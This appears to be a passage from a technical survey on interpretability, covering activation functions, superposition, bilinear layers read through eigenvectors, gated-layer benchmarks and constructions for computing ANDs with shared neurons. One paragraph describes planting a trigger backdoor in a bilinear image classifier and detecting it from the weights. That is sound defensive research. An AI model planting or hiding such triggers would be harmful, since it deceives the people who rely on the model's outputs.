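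Networks with a linear hidden layer could hardly fit the training examples, and those with tanh generalized very poorly to new examples. Quadratic and ReLU networks generalized well when the weight decay was suitable. The proposed explanation is that the task needs the second-order part of the activation function. Near zero, tanh(z) is approximately z − z³/3, which has no squared term, while the quadratic function has only a squared term. ReLU isn't smooth at zero, so this expansion doesn't apply to it.

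The storage model needs a readout that suppresses interference, whereas this task needs a function that can combine two inputs. Tanh does badly at both, but for different reasons. The choice of activation function also matters in recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves over time. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) found that networks with different activation functions solved the same tasks with different circuits and behaved differently on unfamiliar kinds of input.

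### Which orderings replicate

The most reliable difference between readout activations is that tanh produces much less superposition than ReLU, at least when absent features have the value 0. This result held in Lad and Kostolansky's experiments and both informal reruns, and the calculation for antipodal pairs predicts it.

GELU and SiLU probably produce somewhat less superposition than ReLU. The calculation and Lad and Kostolansky's phase diagrams support this, but the reruns gave inconsistent results, and no one has reported enough repeated runs of any experiment to measure the difference. The 2022 phase diagrams by Scherlis and colleagues are also inconclusive.

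The sigmoid and SoLU have no stable place in the ordering. Ranking them reliably would require a count of recovered features that doesn't depend on weight length, as well as losses and results from several random starts for every activation function.

In the hidden layer, ReLU neurons specialized more than tanh neurons in one study and more than sigmoid neurons in another. This fits the explanation that functions flat at both ends discourage specialization. Neither study tested GELU or SiLU, the functions closest to those in current language models. Given Jermyn and colleagues' results with GELU, a fair comparison with ReLU would have to tune the starting biases separately for each function.

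## 2023 to 2026: bilinear and gated layers in place of elementwise functions

The ReLU, GELU and tanh layers compared so far apply a function to each neuron separately. Many current language models instead use gated layers, which multiply two linear maps of the input and apply an activation function to only one of them. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued for removing this last function as well. That leaves the bilinear layer,

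g(x) = (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x),

followed by an output matrix that mixes the neurons. The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output. But its weights describe it exactly in the language of linear algebra, which isn't true of a ReLU layer.

### From two weight matrices to one quadratic form

Take one neuron, with row a of W₁ and row b of W₂. It computes

(a·x)(b·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ xᵢxⱼ.

Each product xᵢxⱼ has a fixed coefficient aᵢbⱼ. If the input has d dimensions, these coefficients fill a d × d matrix, abᵀ. Stacking the matrices of all m neurons gives an m × d × d block of numbers, called a third-order tensor, which depends only on the weights.

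The rest of the network reads weighted sums of the neurons. For weights u₁, …, uₘ, which together make up an output direction u, the sum is

y = Σₖ uₖ(aₖ·x)(bₖ·x) = xᵀ(Σₖ uₖaₖbₖᵀ)x.

One matrix therefore describes everything the layer contributes to that output. Because xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum of the matrix's (i, j) and (j, i) entries matters, so an analyst can replace both entries by their average. The result is a symmetric matrix Q with y = xᵀQx. Symmetric matrices have real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors vᵢ, so

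y = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

Each eigenvector contributes its own squared term, and there are no cross terms.

The smallest example is a neuron with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), which outputs x₁x₂. The matrix abᵀ has a single 1 in its upper right corner. Averaging gives

Q = [0, 1/2; 1/2, 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives half of (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives minus half of (1, −1). The eigenvalues are therefore 1/2 and −1/2. With the eigenvectors scaled to length 1, the formula becomes

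x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4,

the identity that served earlier as an example of a computation with shared neurons. If only x₁ is active, the two squares cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first square gives 4/4 = 1 and the second gives 0.

A bilinear neuron has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, (a·b + ‖a‖‖b‖)/2 and (a·b − ‖a‖‖b‖)/2. If a and b are equal, the second is zero and the neuron squares a·x, as in the quadratic toy model of 2022.

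Biases fit the same scheme, because appending a constant 1 to x makes (a·x + α)(b·x + β) a product of two linear maps. Expanding it gives pairwise products of the entries of x, a linear part and a constant.

Different weights can give the same Q. For example, swapping W₁ and W₂ changes every neuron's weights but not the function. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrized tensors are equal, and *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compare layers without running them on data.

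### Why ReLU and GELU layers have no such form

The output of a bilinear layer is a polynomial of degree two in its inputs. ReLU isn't a polynomial, because it is zero for every negative number, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere. GELU and SiLU aren't polynomials either, because they approach zero for very negative inputs, while every non-constant polynomial grows without limit in magnitude. So no fixed tensor of any size can reproduce these functions exactly.

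The effects of individual features and pairs of features can fail to predict a ReLU neuron's output. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) on features that are 0 or 1. With only the first feature active, the output is 1. Adding either the second or the third lowers it by 1, while the second and third together give 0 without the first. Summing these effects predicts −1 when all three are active, but the neuron outputs 0, because once the third feature has brought the output to 0, adding the second can't lower it further.

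Sharkey describes the same difficulty using a modifier vector m(x). Any elementwise layer can be written as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where m(x) gives the fraction of each neuron's input that passes through. For ReLU, the entries of m(x) are 0 or 1. An analyst must run the layer on x to find them, so this form doesn't explain how they depend on x. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is W₁x, a linear function of the input.

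A ReLU layer is linear on inputs that activate the same neurons, but a layer of m neurons can have up to 2ᵐ different sets of active neurons. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) argues that this piecewise structure entangles representations, so editing weights to suppress one behaviour may damage others.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) fits quadratic functions to ordinary layers and applies the same eigenvector analysis to the fit. This keeps the original architecture, but the analysis describes the fitted functions, which only approximate the layers.

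### Sharkey's proposal

Sharkey's note contains no experiments. Its main argument concerns features. Suppose that the input to a bilinear layer stores features along directions wᵢ, so that h = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ. Then

y = hᵀQh = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ (wᵢᵀQwⱼ).

The number wᵢᵀQwⱼ measures how strongly features i and j together drive the output y. With three active features, y is the sum of six contributions, three from single features and three from pairs. Sharkey calls this additively pairwise nonlinearity and contrasts it with the full nonlinearity of a ReLU layer.

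A network might represent exponentially many features, too many to list. Sharkey hoped researchers could instead learn how a layer constructs features from a smaller set of simpler ones, much as a programmer can understand a program without listing every possible run.

With the same algebra, a transformer with bilinear MLP layers can also be written as a sum of separate paths. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had done this for transformers that contained only attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. They left out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical model's parameters. In a one-layer model with a bilinear MLP, the MLP's output splits into four parts, according to whether each of its two factors comes directly from the token embedding or through an attention head.

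### Reading image classifiers from their weights

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried the eigenvector method on trained networks in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024). Pearce and Dooms followed with *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), written with a larger team that included Sharkey. Their simplest networks had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output, and classified MNIST images of handwritten digits. For each digit, the output weights give the direction u, which determines Q. Multiplying an eigenvector of Q by the embedding weights turns it into an image.

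Many of the leading eigenvectors looked like a digit or a part of one. For the digit 5, the first two with positive eigenvalues responded to the horizontal top stroke at different heights, and the next two to the lower part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues responded to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. In networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the leading eigenvectors mostly detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

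In the first paper, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered the accuracy of a 300-dimensional network by less than 1%. The leading eigenvectors were similar between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. Even the leading eigenvectors of a 30-dimensional network had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 to those of the 300-dimensional one.

MNIST is easy and its output directions are known in advance, so low rank there is weak evidence about harder tasks. A task with a known answer is a more informative test, and Pearce and colleagues took one from an interpretability contest. The network must output "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture with light and dark reversed. They trained a bilinear network on this task and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest near zero. Its eigenvector was positive on the strokes of the target and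 negative around them. Because the layer squares the image's inner product with this eigenvector, the original and its reverse both give a large output. Earlier solvers had worked on a different architecture and needed the dataset and a hint. However, the task suits a quadratic layer unusually well, and the bilinear network needed biases to set its decision threshold.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to build adversarial patterns, without running the network or training anything. Adding these patterns to images made the network misclassify the images as a chosen digit. The patterns lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions of themselves, so the eigenvectors describe directions that the network uses.

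### Noise and weight decay

Without regularization, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels at the edges of the image, which are rarely lit. This sign of overfitting is visible in the weights alone. Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the input of every layer during training, which removed the edge patterns and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay smoothed the eigenvectors further but reduced accuracy. Combining noise and weight decay gave about the same accuracy as no regularization.

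In the main text of the second paper, Pearce and colleagues write that more input noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, but their measurements in an appendix show the reverse. They estimated the number of important eigenvalues by (Σ|λᵢ|)²/Σλᵢ², which equals r when r eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. Noise increased this number and made each important eigenvector depend on fewer pixels. Weight decay reduced the number and hardly changed the eigenvectors' contents. The measurements are a better guide to the effect on rank than the claim in the main text.

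### Language models and features from sparse autoencoders

The first language model in this work had one layer and 22 million parameters, and was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple generated children's stories. Pearce and colleagues examined the output direction for the word "swim" after subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs. One eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and another, with a negative eigenvalue, responded to water in other settings, such as rain, puddles and baths. The eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue was polysemantic, responding both to phrases such as "love to" and to putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit".

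In deeper models, the outputs of an MLP layer feed many later components, so there is no obvious list of output directions. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the layers' inputs and outputs and used the resulting features as directions. Their main example comes from a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. One output feature raises the probability of words like "good" after a negation, in contexts that would otherwise favour words like "bad". Another does the opposite, and the two directions are almost exactly antipodal, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

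The first of these features works much like the product x₁x₂. Its Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. When only a feature for negative sentiment is active, it activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. If a feature for negation is also active, the positive eigenvector contributes more than the negative one. The two eigenvectors together predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 on inputs where it was active, and 0.76 for large activations. The team chose this circuit because it was clear, so it doesn't show what the method typically finds.

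To see how common low rank was, they repeated the approximation for many features in the TinyStories model and in two models of 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features exceeded 0.75 with two. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for about 56% of the variance, so two eigenvectors out of several hundred capture much of it but leave a lot unexplained. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations on other inputs were generally lower.

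The result depended heavily on the autoencoder. In the largest model, the team trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the previous one. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Low rank therefore depends partly on which directions the analyst chooses, and a poorly trained autoencoder can hide it. Training an autoencoder also requires a dataset, whereas the method's appeal was that it needed only weights.

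### Several layers at once

An analyst can extend the method to a deep network by treating each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before. The number of eigenvectors then grows exponentially with depth, reaching 90,000 for each digit with two layers of 300 dimensions.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) analyze a whole stack of bilinear layers as one polynomial, whose degree doubles with each layer, rather than analyzing each layer separately. Their algorithm finds the directions between layers that matter most to the whole network's function. In a three-layer classifier of photographed house numbers, with 256 dimensions between layers, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy and about 90% with a small loss. When they weighted dimensions by how much each contributed, the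 four connections between layers used only about 2, 3, 13 and 6 dimensions, compared with 83 to 229 when they analyzed each layer separately.

About 90% of the weight in the first two of these layers went to interactions with the constant input, which made those layers nearly linear. The network was easy to interpret partly because it made little use of its nonlinearity. It was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than a ReLU network at every depth tested, although the paper's summary calls the accuracy equal.

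Reading a function from a network's weights can help detect a hidden change without knowing what triggers it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the same kind of images, then trained it further so that a small black diamond made it classify an image as "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%. They scored each comparison method by how sharply it separated the network's states before and after the change. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, comparing raw weights 0.15, and their tensor measure 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9". Comparing outputs on images with the trigger scored 0.62, but that requires already knowing the trigger.

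The measure was also applied to a two-layer language model in which both factors of attention were bilinear. The calculation works only with polynomial functions, so it doesn't apply to most current models.

### What the change costs in performance

The first relevant comparison is *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, in which Noam Shazeer trained 12-layer transformers to fill in missing text. A gated layer has three weight matrices and an ordinary one has two, so Shazeer gave the gated models 2,048 neurons per layer instead of 3,072 to keep the number of parameters the same. The table gives the loss on unseen text after the full training run.

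| Layer | What one neuron computes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, a·x) | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(a·x) | 1.679 |
| Swish | Swish(a·x) | 1.683 |
| GLU | (a·x) · sigmoid(b·x) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | (a·x)(b·x) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | (a·x) · max(0, b·x) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | (a·x) · Swish(b·x) | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | (a·x) · GELU(b·x) | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer beat all three elementwise functions by about 0.03 and trailed the best gated layers by about 0.015. Each model had only one full run. Four shorter runs of each model varied by 0.003 to 0.010, so the gap to ReLU is more reliable than the gap to SwiGLU.

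*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), a later comparison of models with 223 million parameters, supports the general pattern. The standard transformer and its GELU and Swish versions ended within 0.002 of each other, while GLU, ReGLU and GEGLU improved on the standard model by 0.03 to 0.06. Multiplying two linear maps therefore seems to matter more than the choice among ReLU, GELU and Swish.

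Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models on TinyStories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReGLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model's loss, but each pass took longer. After equal training time, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU.

In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025), five gates differed by only 0.0045 on TinyStories, too little to rank them. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear network had the highest final loss of the five, but its accuracy of 84.6% was between the ReLU gate's 84.2% and the GELU gate's 86.8%.

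The largest bilinear models trained from scratch in this work have about 500 million parameters. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, measured how much web text each model needed to reach a fixed loss. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers were about equal. Also replacing the softmax in attention with a bilinear version required about 4% more data. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. The estimate is uncertain because softmax attention ran on faster code and the two had different numbers of parameters. In models about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs suspects that the training settings favoured softmax attention at that size, but nobody has tested this with a wider search.

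Researchers can also convert an existing SwiGLU model into a bilinear one by lowering β in Swish from 1 to 0. Swish multiplies z by sigmoid(βz), which is 1/2 for every z when β = 0, so the layer becomes bilinear. Pearce and colleagues did this to the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. After 500 million tokens of further training, its loss was 2.354, compared with 2.294 for a version that kept its gate and had stopped improving after 105 million tokens. They warn that the conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, so findings about the converted model may not apply to the original.

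### What the gate's activation adds

GLU and SwiGLU are neither elementwise layers nor bilinear ones. A SwiGLU neuron computes

(a·x) · Swish(b·x) = (a·x)(b·x) · sigmoid(b·x),

which is the bilinear neuron's output times a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is near 1 when b·x is large, 1/2 at zero and near 0 when b·x is very negative. ReGLU replaces it with a switch that is either 1 or 0. GLU has only the sigmoid and not the second linear factor. For small b·x, the sigmoid is roughly 1/2 + (b·x)/4, so GLU then behaves like a mixture of a linear and a bilinear layer.

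The gating factor lets a neuron respond to x but not to −x, whereas a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for both. The gating factor also lets a neuron shut off when its second input is low, which matters for interference.

For a given input, the output of a SwiGLU layer still has the form xᵀQx, but each neuron's contribution to Q is now multiplied by sigmoid(bₖ·x), so Q changes with x. An analyst can no longer compute one set of eigenvectors valid for every input, add up fixed pairwise interactions between features, or test from the weights whether two layers compute the same function. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, a method that works within this limitation by writing an entire ordinary transformer as a single linear operator that depends on the input.

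Abohwo and Mosen looked for a compromise. Their gate is

σ(z) = (z − 0.01·sgn(z)) / (1 + 0.5|z|),

which is nearly linear for small z and levels off towards 2 for large z. On MNIST, the leading eigenvectors computed from its weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network, and the others at least 0.5. This shows that the two networks learned similar weights. It doesn't make the eigenvectors an exact account of the new layer, because the gate isn't a polynomial and the calculation ignores it.

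Nobody has a settled explanation for why gating improves language models. Shazeer jokingly attributed the improvement to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons poorly understood.

### What happens to superposition

A bilinear layer has no threshold, so it can't delete small or negative interference as the ReLU readout of the storage model does.

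Suppose a layer should output 1 when on/off features 1 and 2 are both active. Their directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the direction of an unrelated feature 3 has an inner product of 0.1 with each. The table compares the bilinear neuron (w₁·h)(w₂·h) with a ReGLU neuron whose gate has a bias of −0.2 and a ReLU neuron that computes max(0, w₁·h + w₂·h − 1.2). The ReGLU and ReLU neurons are rescaled to output 1 when only features 1 and 2 are active.

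| Active features | Bilinear | ReGLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 only | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

Multiplication shrinks the false signal to 0.01 when feature 3 is alone, because both factors are small. But it passes the error through when one of the correct features is present. The gate removes the interference from the factor it acts on and leaves the other unchanged. The ReLU removes the interference in every row, but it loses graded values. When features 1 and 2 are both at half strength, it outputs 0, while the product is 0.25.

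Some superposition works without a threshold. For example, two on/off features can share one dimension as an antipodal pair, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A bilinear neuron with a bias can compute h(h + 1)/2, which matches a ReLU on these inputs: it is 1 when only the first feature is active and 0 when only the second or neither is active. When the first feature is at half strength, the neuron gives 0.375 instead of 0.5, and the matching neuron for the second feature gives −0.125 instead of 0. Without the bias, and with no constant component in the input, the neuron can only output a multiple of h², which is the same for both features. A bilinear layer's ability to use antipodal pairs thus depends on the bias, which Pearce and colleagues left out of their language models because it didn't improve performance.

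Overlap in the input also limits what the eigenvectors can reveal. They are always perpendicular, but features in superposition aren't. If an output responds equally to the squares of two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, the eigenvectors are w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The leading eigenvector is then a blend of two features. With three features at 120 degrees in two dimensions, as in the colour example, the output is

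(w₁·h)² + (w₂·h)² + (w₃·h)² = (3/2)‖h‖².

Here every direction is an eigenvector, so the weights for this output don't reveal the directions of the three features. Another output that weights the features unequally could still separate them.

Pearce and colleagues expected something of this kind, predicting that sparse inputs, as in language, would encourage polysemantic eigenvectors. They suggested combining the method with dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. Their later work combines the two, but they assume four or more features per dimension when building the autoencoders, so the results can't show whether bilinear layers store fewer.

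Bilinear autoencoders change the tool that extracts the features, not the model under study. A standard sparse autoencoder represents a feature as one direction. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), each feature is a product of two linear functions of the activations, and the autoencoder reconstructs the products of pairs of activations. A follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), reports that multidimensional structures are common in the activations of language models. The recovered subspaces are stable, although the individual components within them differ. The three-colour example suggests one reason, since a quadratic function can determine a plane without determining any direction in it. If many features are multidimensional, counting directions, as the toy models do, misses part of what a layer stores.

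None of these studies measured how much superposition a bilinear layer uses compared with a ReLU layer of the same size. Sharkey sketched an experiment that would come close, but didn't run it, and neither did the later studies of bilinear layers. In this experiment, the layer would compute (1 + W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x), with a penalty that keeps W₁x small so that the layer stays close to linear. Varying the penalty would control how much superposition the network can use, and the change in loss would show how much the network's performance depends on superposition.

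## 2024 to 2026: computing with shared neurons

Since 2024, researchers have used logical ANDs to study how many functions a layer can compute when it has fewer neurons than functions. The layer must compute an AND for every pair of features, whereas the absolute-value model of 2022 had to compute one function per feature. When features are either 0 or 1, the AND of two features is their product, so a bilinear neuron computes it directly. A ReLU neuron can compute it by adding the two features and subtracting 1.

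### The universal AND

Hänni and colleagues start with n on/off features, at most k of which are active at once. One layer of m neurons must compute the AND of every pair in a form that a linear readout can recover. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. Every readout must be within ε of the correct value, whereas the storage models only keep the average error small and use an extra ReLU per feature to reduce errors in the output.

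A network can compute the AND of each pair of features i and j with a separate neuron, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1). Hänni and colleagues instead share neurons among pairs. Each neuron's weight on each feature is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and every neuron has a bias of −1. To read out the AND of features i and j, the network averages the outputs of all neurons with a weight of 1 on both.

| Active features among i and j | Correct value | Output of each averaged neuron | Average error |
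|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 plus the number of other active features it reads | (k − 2)q |
| One | 0 | The number of other active features it reads | (k − 1)q |
| Neither | 0 | That number minus 1, or 0 if this is negative | About k(k − 1)q²/2 |

The bias cancels the input from exactly one active feature, so errors arise only when a neuron also reads other active features. With k = 3 and q = 0.05, the average error is 0.05 when both features in the pair are active, 0.10 when one is, and 0.007 when neither is. A layer of 10,000 neurons computes nearly half a million ANDs, with about mq² = 25 neurons reading any given pair. Individual readouts vary around the average errors because 25 neurons is a small sample.

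Lowering q reduces the interference but leaves fewer neurons for each pair. Hänni and colleagues choose q = log²n/√m, which gives each pair about log⁴n neurons, and prove that a width of order log⁸n/ε² is enough. For large n this is far below the n²/2 neurons of the obvious solution. But if the constant factor is 1, the proven width is smaller only above about 10,000 features, even with ε = 1. The theorem therefore describes how the width grows with n but doesn't determine how wide a small network must be.

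### Random layers and curvature

Hänni and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer with random, normally distributed weights and no bias can also compute ANDs. Let a and b be the weights with which a neuron reads features i and j. The readout gives the neuron a positive weight if a and b have the same sign and a negative weight otherwise. If feature i is absent, the sign of a doesn't affect the neuron's output, so the contributions average to zero. If both features are present, neurons whose a and b have the same sign receive more widely spread inputs, and a ReLU turns a wider spread into a higher average output.

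They took this idea from the quadratic activation function, where the square of a + b plus other inputs contains the term 2ab. A short calculation extends it to any activation function f. Let the readout weight be ab, which Hänni and colleagues note would also work. If the weights are independent standard normal variables and both features are active, the average over neurons is

E[ab · f(z)] = E[f″(z)],

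where z is the neuron's input, which has variance k. The AND signal is thus the average curvature of the activation function.

A linear function has no curvature, so it gives no signal. Tanh's curvature has opposite signs on either side of zero, so without a bias it averages to zero and this readout fails, although another could work. The quadratic function has a curvature of 2 everywhere. ReLU's curvature is all at its corner and averages 1/√(2πk). GELU's average approaches ReLU's as k grows.

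The other active features add noise. For large k, the typical error is about

√E[f(z)²] / (E[f″(z)] · √m),

which is 1.8k/√m for ReLU and 0.9k/√m for the quadratic function. The error depends on k and m in the same way for both, but the quadratic layer needs about a quarter as many neurons for the same accuracy. This factor applies to the readout weights ab, and a better readout might change it.

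### Inputs that already overlap

In these constructions each feature had its own input coordinate. A layer inside a network usually reads features that are already in superposition, so it must estimate each one from an inner product that includes interference. In the sparse construction, a neuron reads about qn features, and each inactive one adds a false signal of random sign and typical size √(k/m). These signals add up to about √(qnk/m), and with q close to 1/√m, the total stays below 1 only if m is larger than about (kn)^(2/3).

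Hänni and colleagues give two figures for the width in this case, about n^(2/3) in their abstract and about √n in their theorem. The estimate above supports n^(2/3) for the sparse construction. Their result for random layers is stronger than either, because for a fixed k, n can be any fixed power of m and the error still shrinks roughly as 1/√m. The proof assumes that all inputs have about the same length, and removing that assumption requires two extra layers.

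A quadratic layer can handle overlapping inputs by computing every product of two input coordinates. If h has r coordinates, the layer can square each coordinate and the sum of every pair, then combine the squares into products, as in the earlier identity for ab. This takes m = r(r + 1)/2 neurons, or 5,050 for r = 100. The readout for features i and j is (wᵢ·h)(wⱼ·h), which is a weighted sum of these products. The only limit on n is the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into r dimensions, which grows exponentially with r and therefore with √m.

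The proofs thus allow more features with a quadratic function than with ReLU. They don't rule out ReLU layers matching it, and for random layers the curvature estimate suggests only a constant advantage.

ReLU has a clearer advantage when several layers follow one another, because each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues place error-correcting layers between the AND layers, using

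3·ReLU(z − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(z − 2/3),

which is exactly 0 for z below 1/3 and exactly 1 for z above 2/3. With these layers, a network of width about n^(2/3), times k² and some logarithms, can follow a logical circuit through many layers. The correction relies on the flat part of the ReLU. A single squaring has no flat part and turns 1 + e into about 1 + 2e. Two quadratic layers can compute 3z² − 2z³, which turns errors of size e near 0 or 1 into errors of about 3e². This shrinks small errors but never removes them completely.

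### A limit that holds for every activation function

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved how large such savings can be when the outputs must also be in superposition. Their network receives overlapping features and must compute a specified list of N pairwise ANDs.

The proof counts the possible tasks. A fixed architecture can perform different tasks only by using different weights, so the weights need enough bits to distinguish all the tasks. This takes on the order of N log N bits, even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is less than one half. For a million ANDs, the possible orderings alone require about 18 million bits. A single square matrix with 8 bits per weight would need about 1,500 neurons to store that many bits. In general, the number of neurons must be at least of order √(N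 log N).

This lower bound doesn't depend on the activation function, because the argument allows the network to compute any function of its weights and input. The bound does depend on each weight having a fixed number of bits and on the weight matrices being square.

Adler and Shavit also construct a ReLU network that computes any such list without errors when the number of active features is bounded. It has a constant number of layers and on the order of √N log N neurons. Another activation function could therefore reduce the width by at most a factor of order √(log N), which is 3.7 for a million ANDs if the constants are equal. Adler and Shavit leave open whether other functions could help more on other problems.

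The universal AND needs far fewer neurons than this bound because its outputs aren't in superposition. Each AND has its own readout vector, whose weights aren't counted. The same layer works for every list of ANDs, and the readout contains the information about which ANDs matter.

The ReLU network also shares neurons differently. When each feature is used in only a few ANDs, every AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed that set. Hänni and colleagues' construction assigns the random sets to features instead. Adler and Shavit report that, in later experiments, small networks trained in the usual way assigned sets of neurons to outputs.

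### How much the bias matters

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated exact constants for a simpler layer. A vector h of m dimensions stores n on/off features along random directions, and k of them are active. Each pair has its own threshold unit, which outputs 1 if

(wᵢ + wⱼ)·h > θ

and 0 otherwise. Only the features share dimensions here, since every AND has a dedicated neuron, and m is the width of the stored vector.

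Without interference, the sum on the left is 0, 1 or 2, and θ must lie between 1 and 2. Interference shifts each feature's readout by a typical amount of √(k/m). The largest shift is about √(k/m)·λ₁ among the k active features and √(k/m)·λ₀ among the inactive ones, where λ₁ = √(2 log k) and λ₀ = √(2 log n). For all the ANDs to be correct at once, two conditions must hold:

- The highest sum for a pair with one active feature, 1 + √(k/m)(λ₁ + λ₀), must be below θ.
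- The lowest sum for a pair with two active features, 2 − 2√(k/m)λ₁, must be above θ.

With θ at the midpoint, 3/2, the first condition is stricter and requires m > 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)². If θ is chosen optimally, adding the two conditions gives m > k(3λ₁ + λ₀)².

The result also depends on what counts as success. Li and colleagues compare a network that is probably correct on every pair with one whose expected number of errors tends to zero. The table gives the necessary width in units of k log n when k grows more slowly than any power of n.

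| Requirement | θ = 3/2 | Best θ |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of errors tends to zero | 16 | 4 |
| The probability of any error tends to zero | 8 | 2 |

Choosing the bias well reduces the width by a factor of four under either requirement. Most of the pairs that could fail have one active feature and one of the many inactive ones. Moving the threshold close to 2 doubles the interference those pairs can tolerate, and the necessary width is inversely proportional to the square of that tolerance. The rows differ because an active feature occasionally has an unusually high readout and makes many pairs fail together, which raises the expected number of failures much more than the probability of at least one.

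The factor of four is a limit that practical sizes don't reach. With a million features and ten active, the formulas give widths of about 2,190 for the midpoint and 1,370 for the best bias, a factor of 1.6. When n = k⁴, the factor is 72/50, or 1.44. When log k is close to log n, the saving disappears and all four widths are about 32k log k.

The choice of bias can still decide whether a network works. The simulations used k = 1,024, n = k⁴, and a width 35% above the threshold for the best bias. The network was correct on every pair in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with a well-chosen bias, but in only two with the midpoint bias.

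These results assume that the active features are a random set. If they are instead the set that interferes most in a given network, the necessary width grows as k² log n. The results are also specific to a step function, whose output is exactly 0 or 1. A ReLU with the same bias would remove the same false signals, but its output for a true pair would still vary with the interference.

### What training finds

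Training may not find any of these constructions. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a ReLU layer followed by a linear readout on the universal AND, with 100 features, three active at a time, and usually 1,000 neurons. Most pairs have no active feature, so Newgas gave pairs with zero, one and two active features equal total weight in the loss.

The trained network was densely connected, with every neuron receiving every feature through one of two weights. In a typical case, about three quarters of the weights were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25, with no apparent pattern. For any two features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each combination of weights. The table gives each group's output with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other features.

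| Weights on the two features | Both active | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Combined readout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout averages each group, adds the averages for the groups with matching weights, subtracts the other two and multiplies the result by 4. It uses the same pattern of signs as the readout for random layers. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the readout weights looked similar, and the trained two-valued weights improved the loss over random ones only by a constant factor. Most of the computation came from a random ReLU layer and a trained readout.

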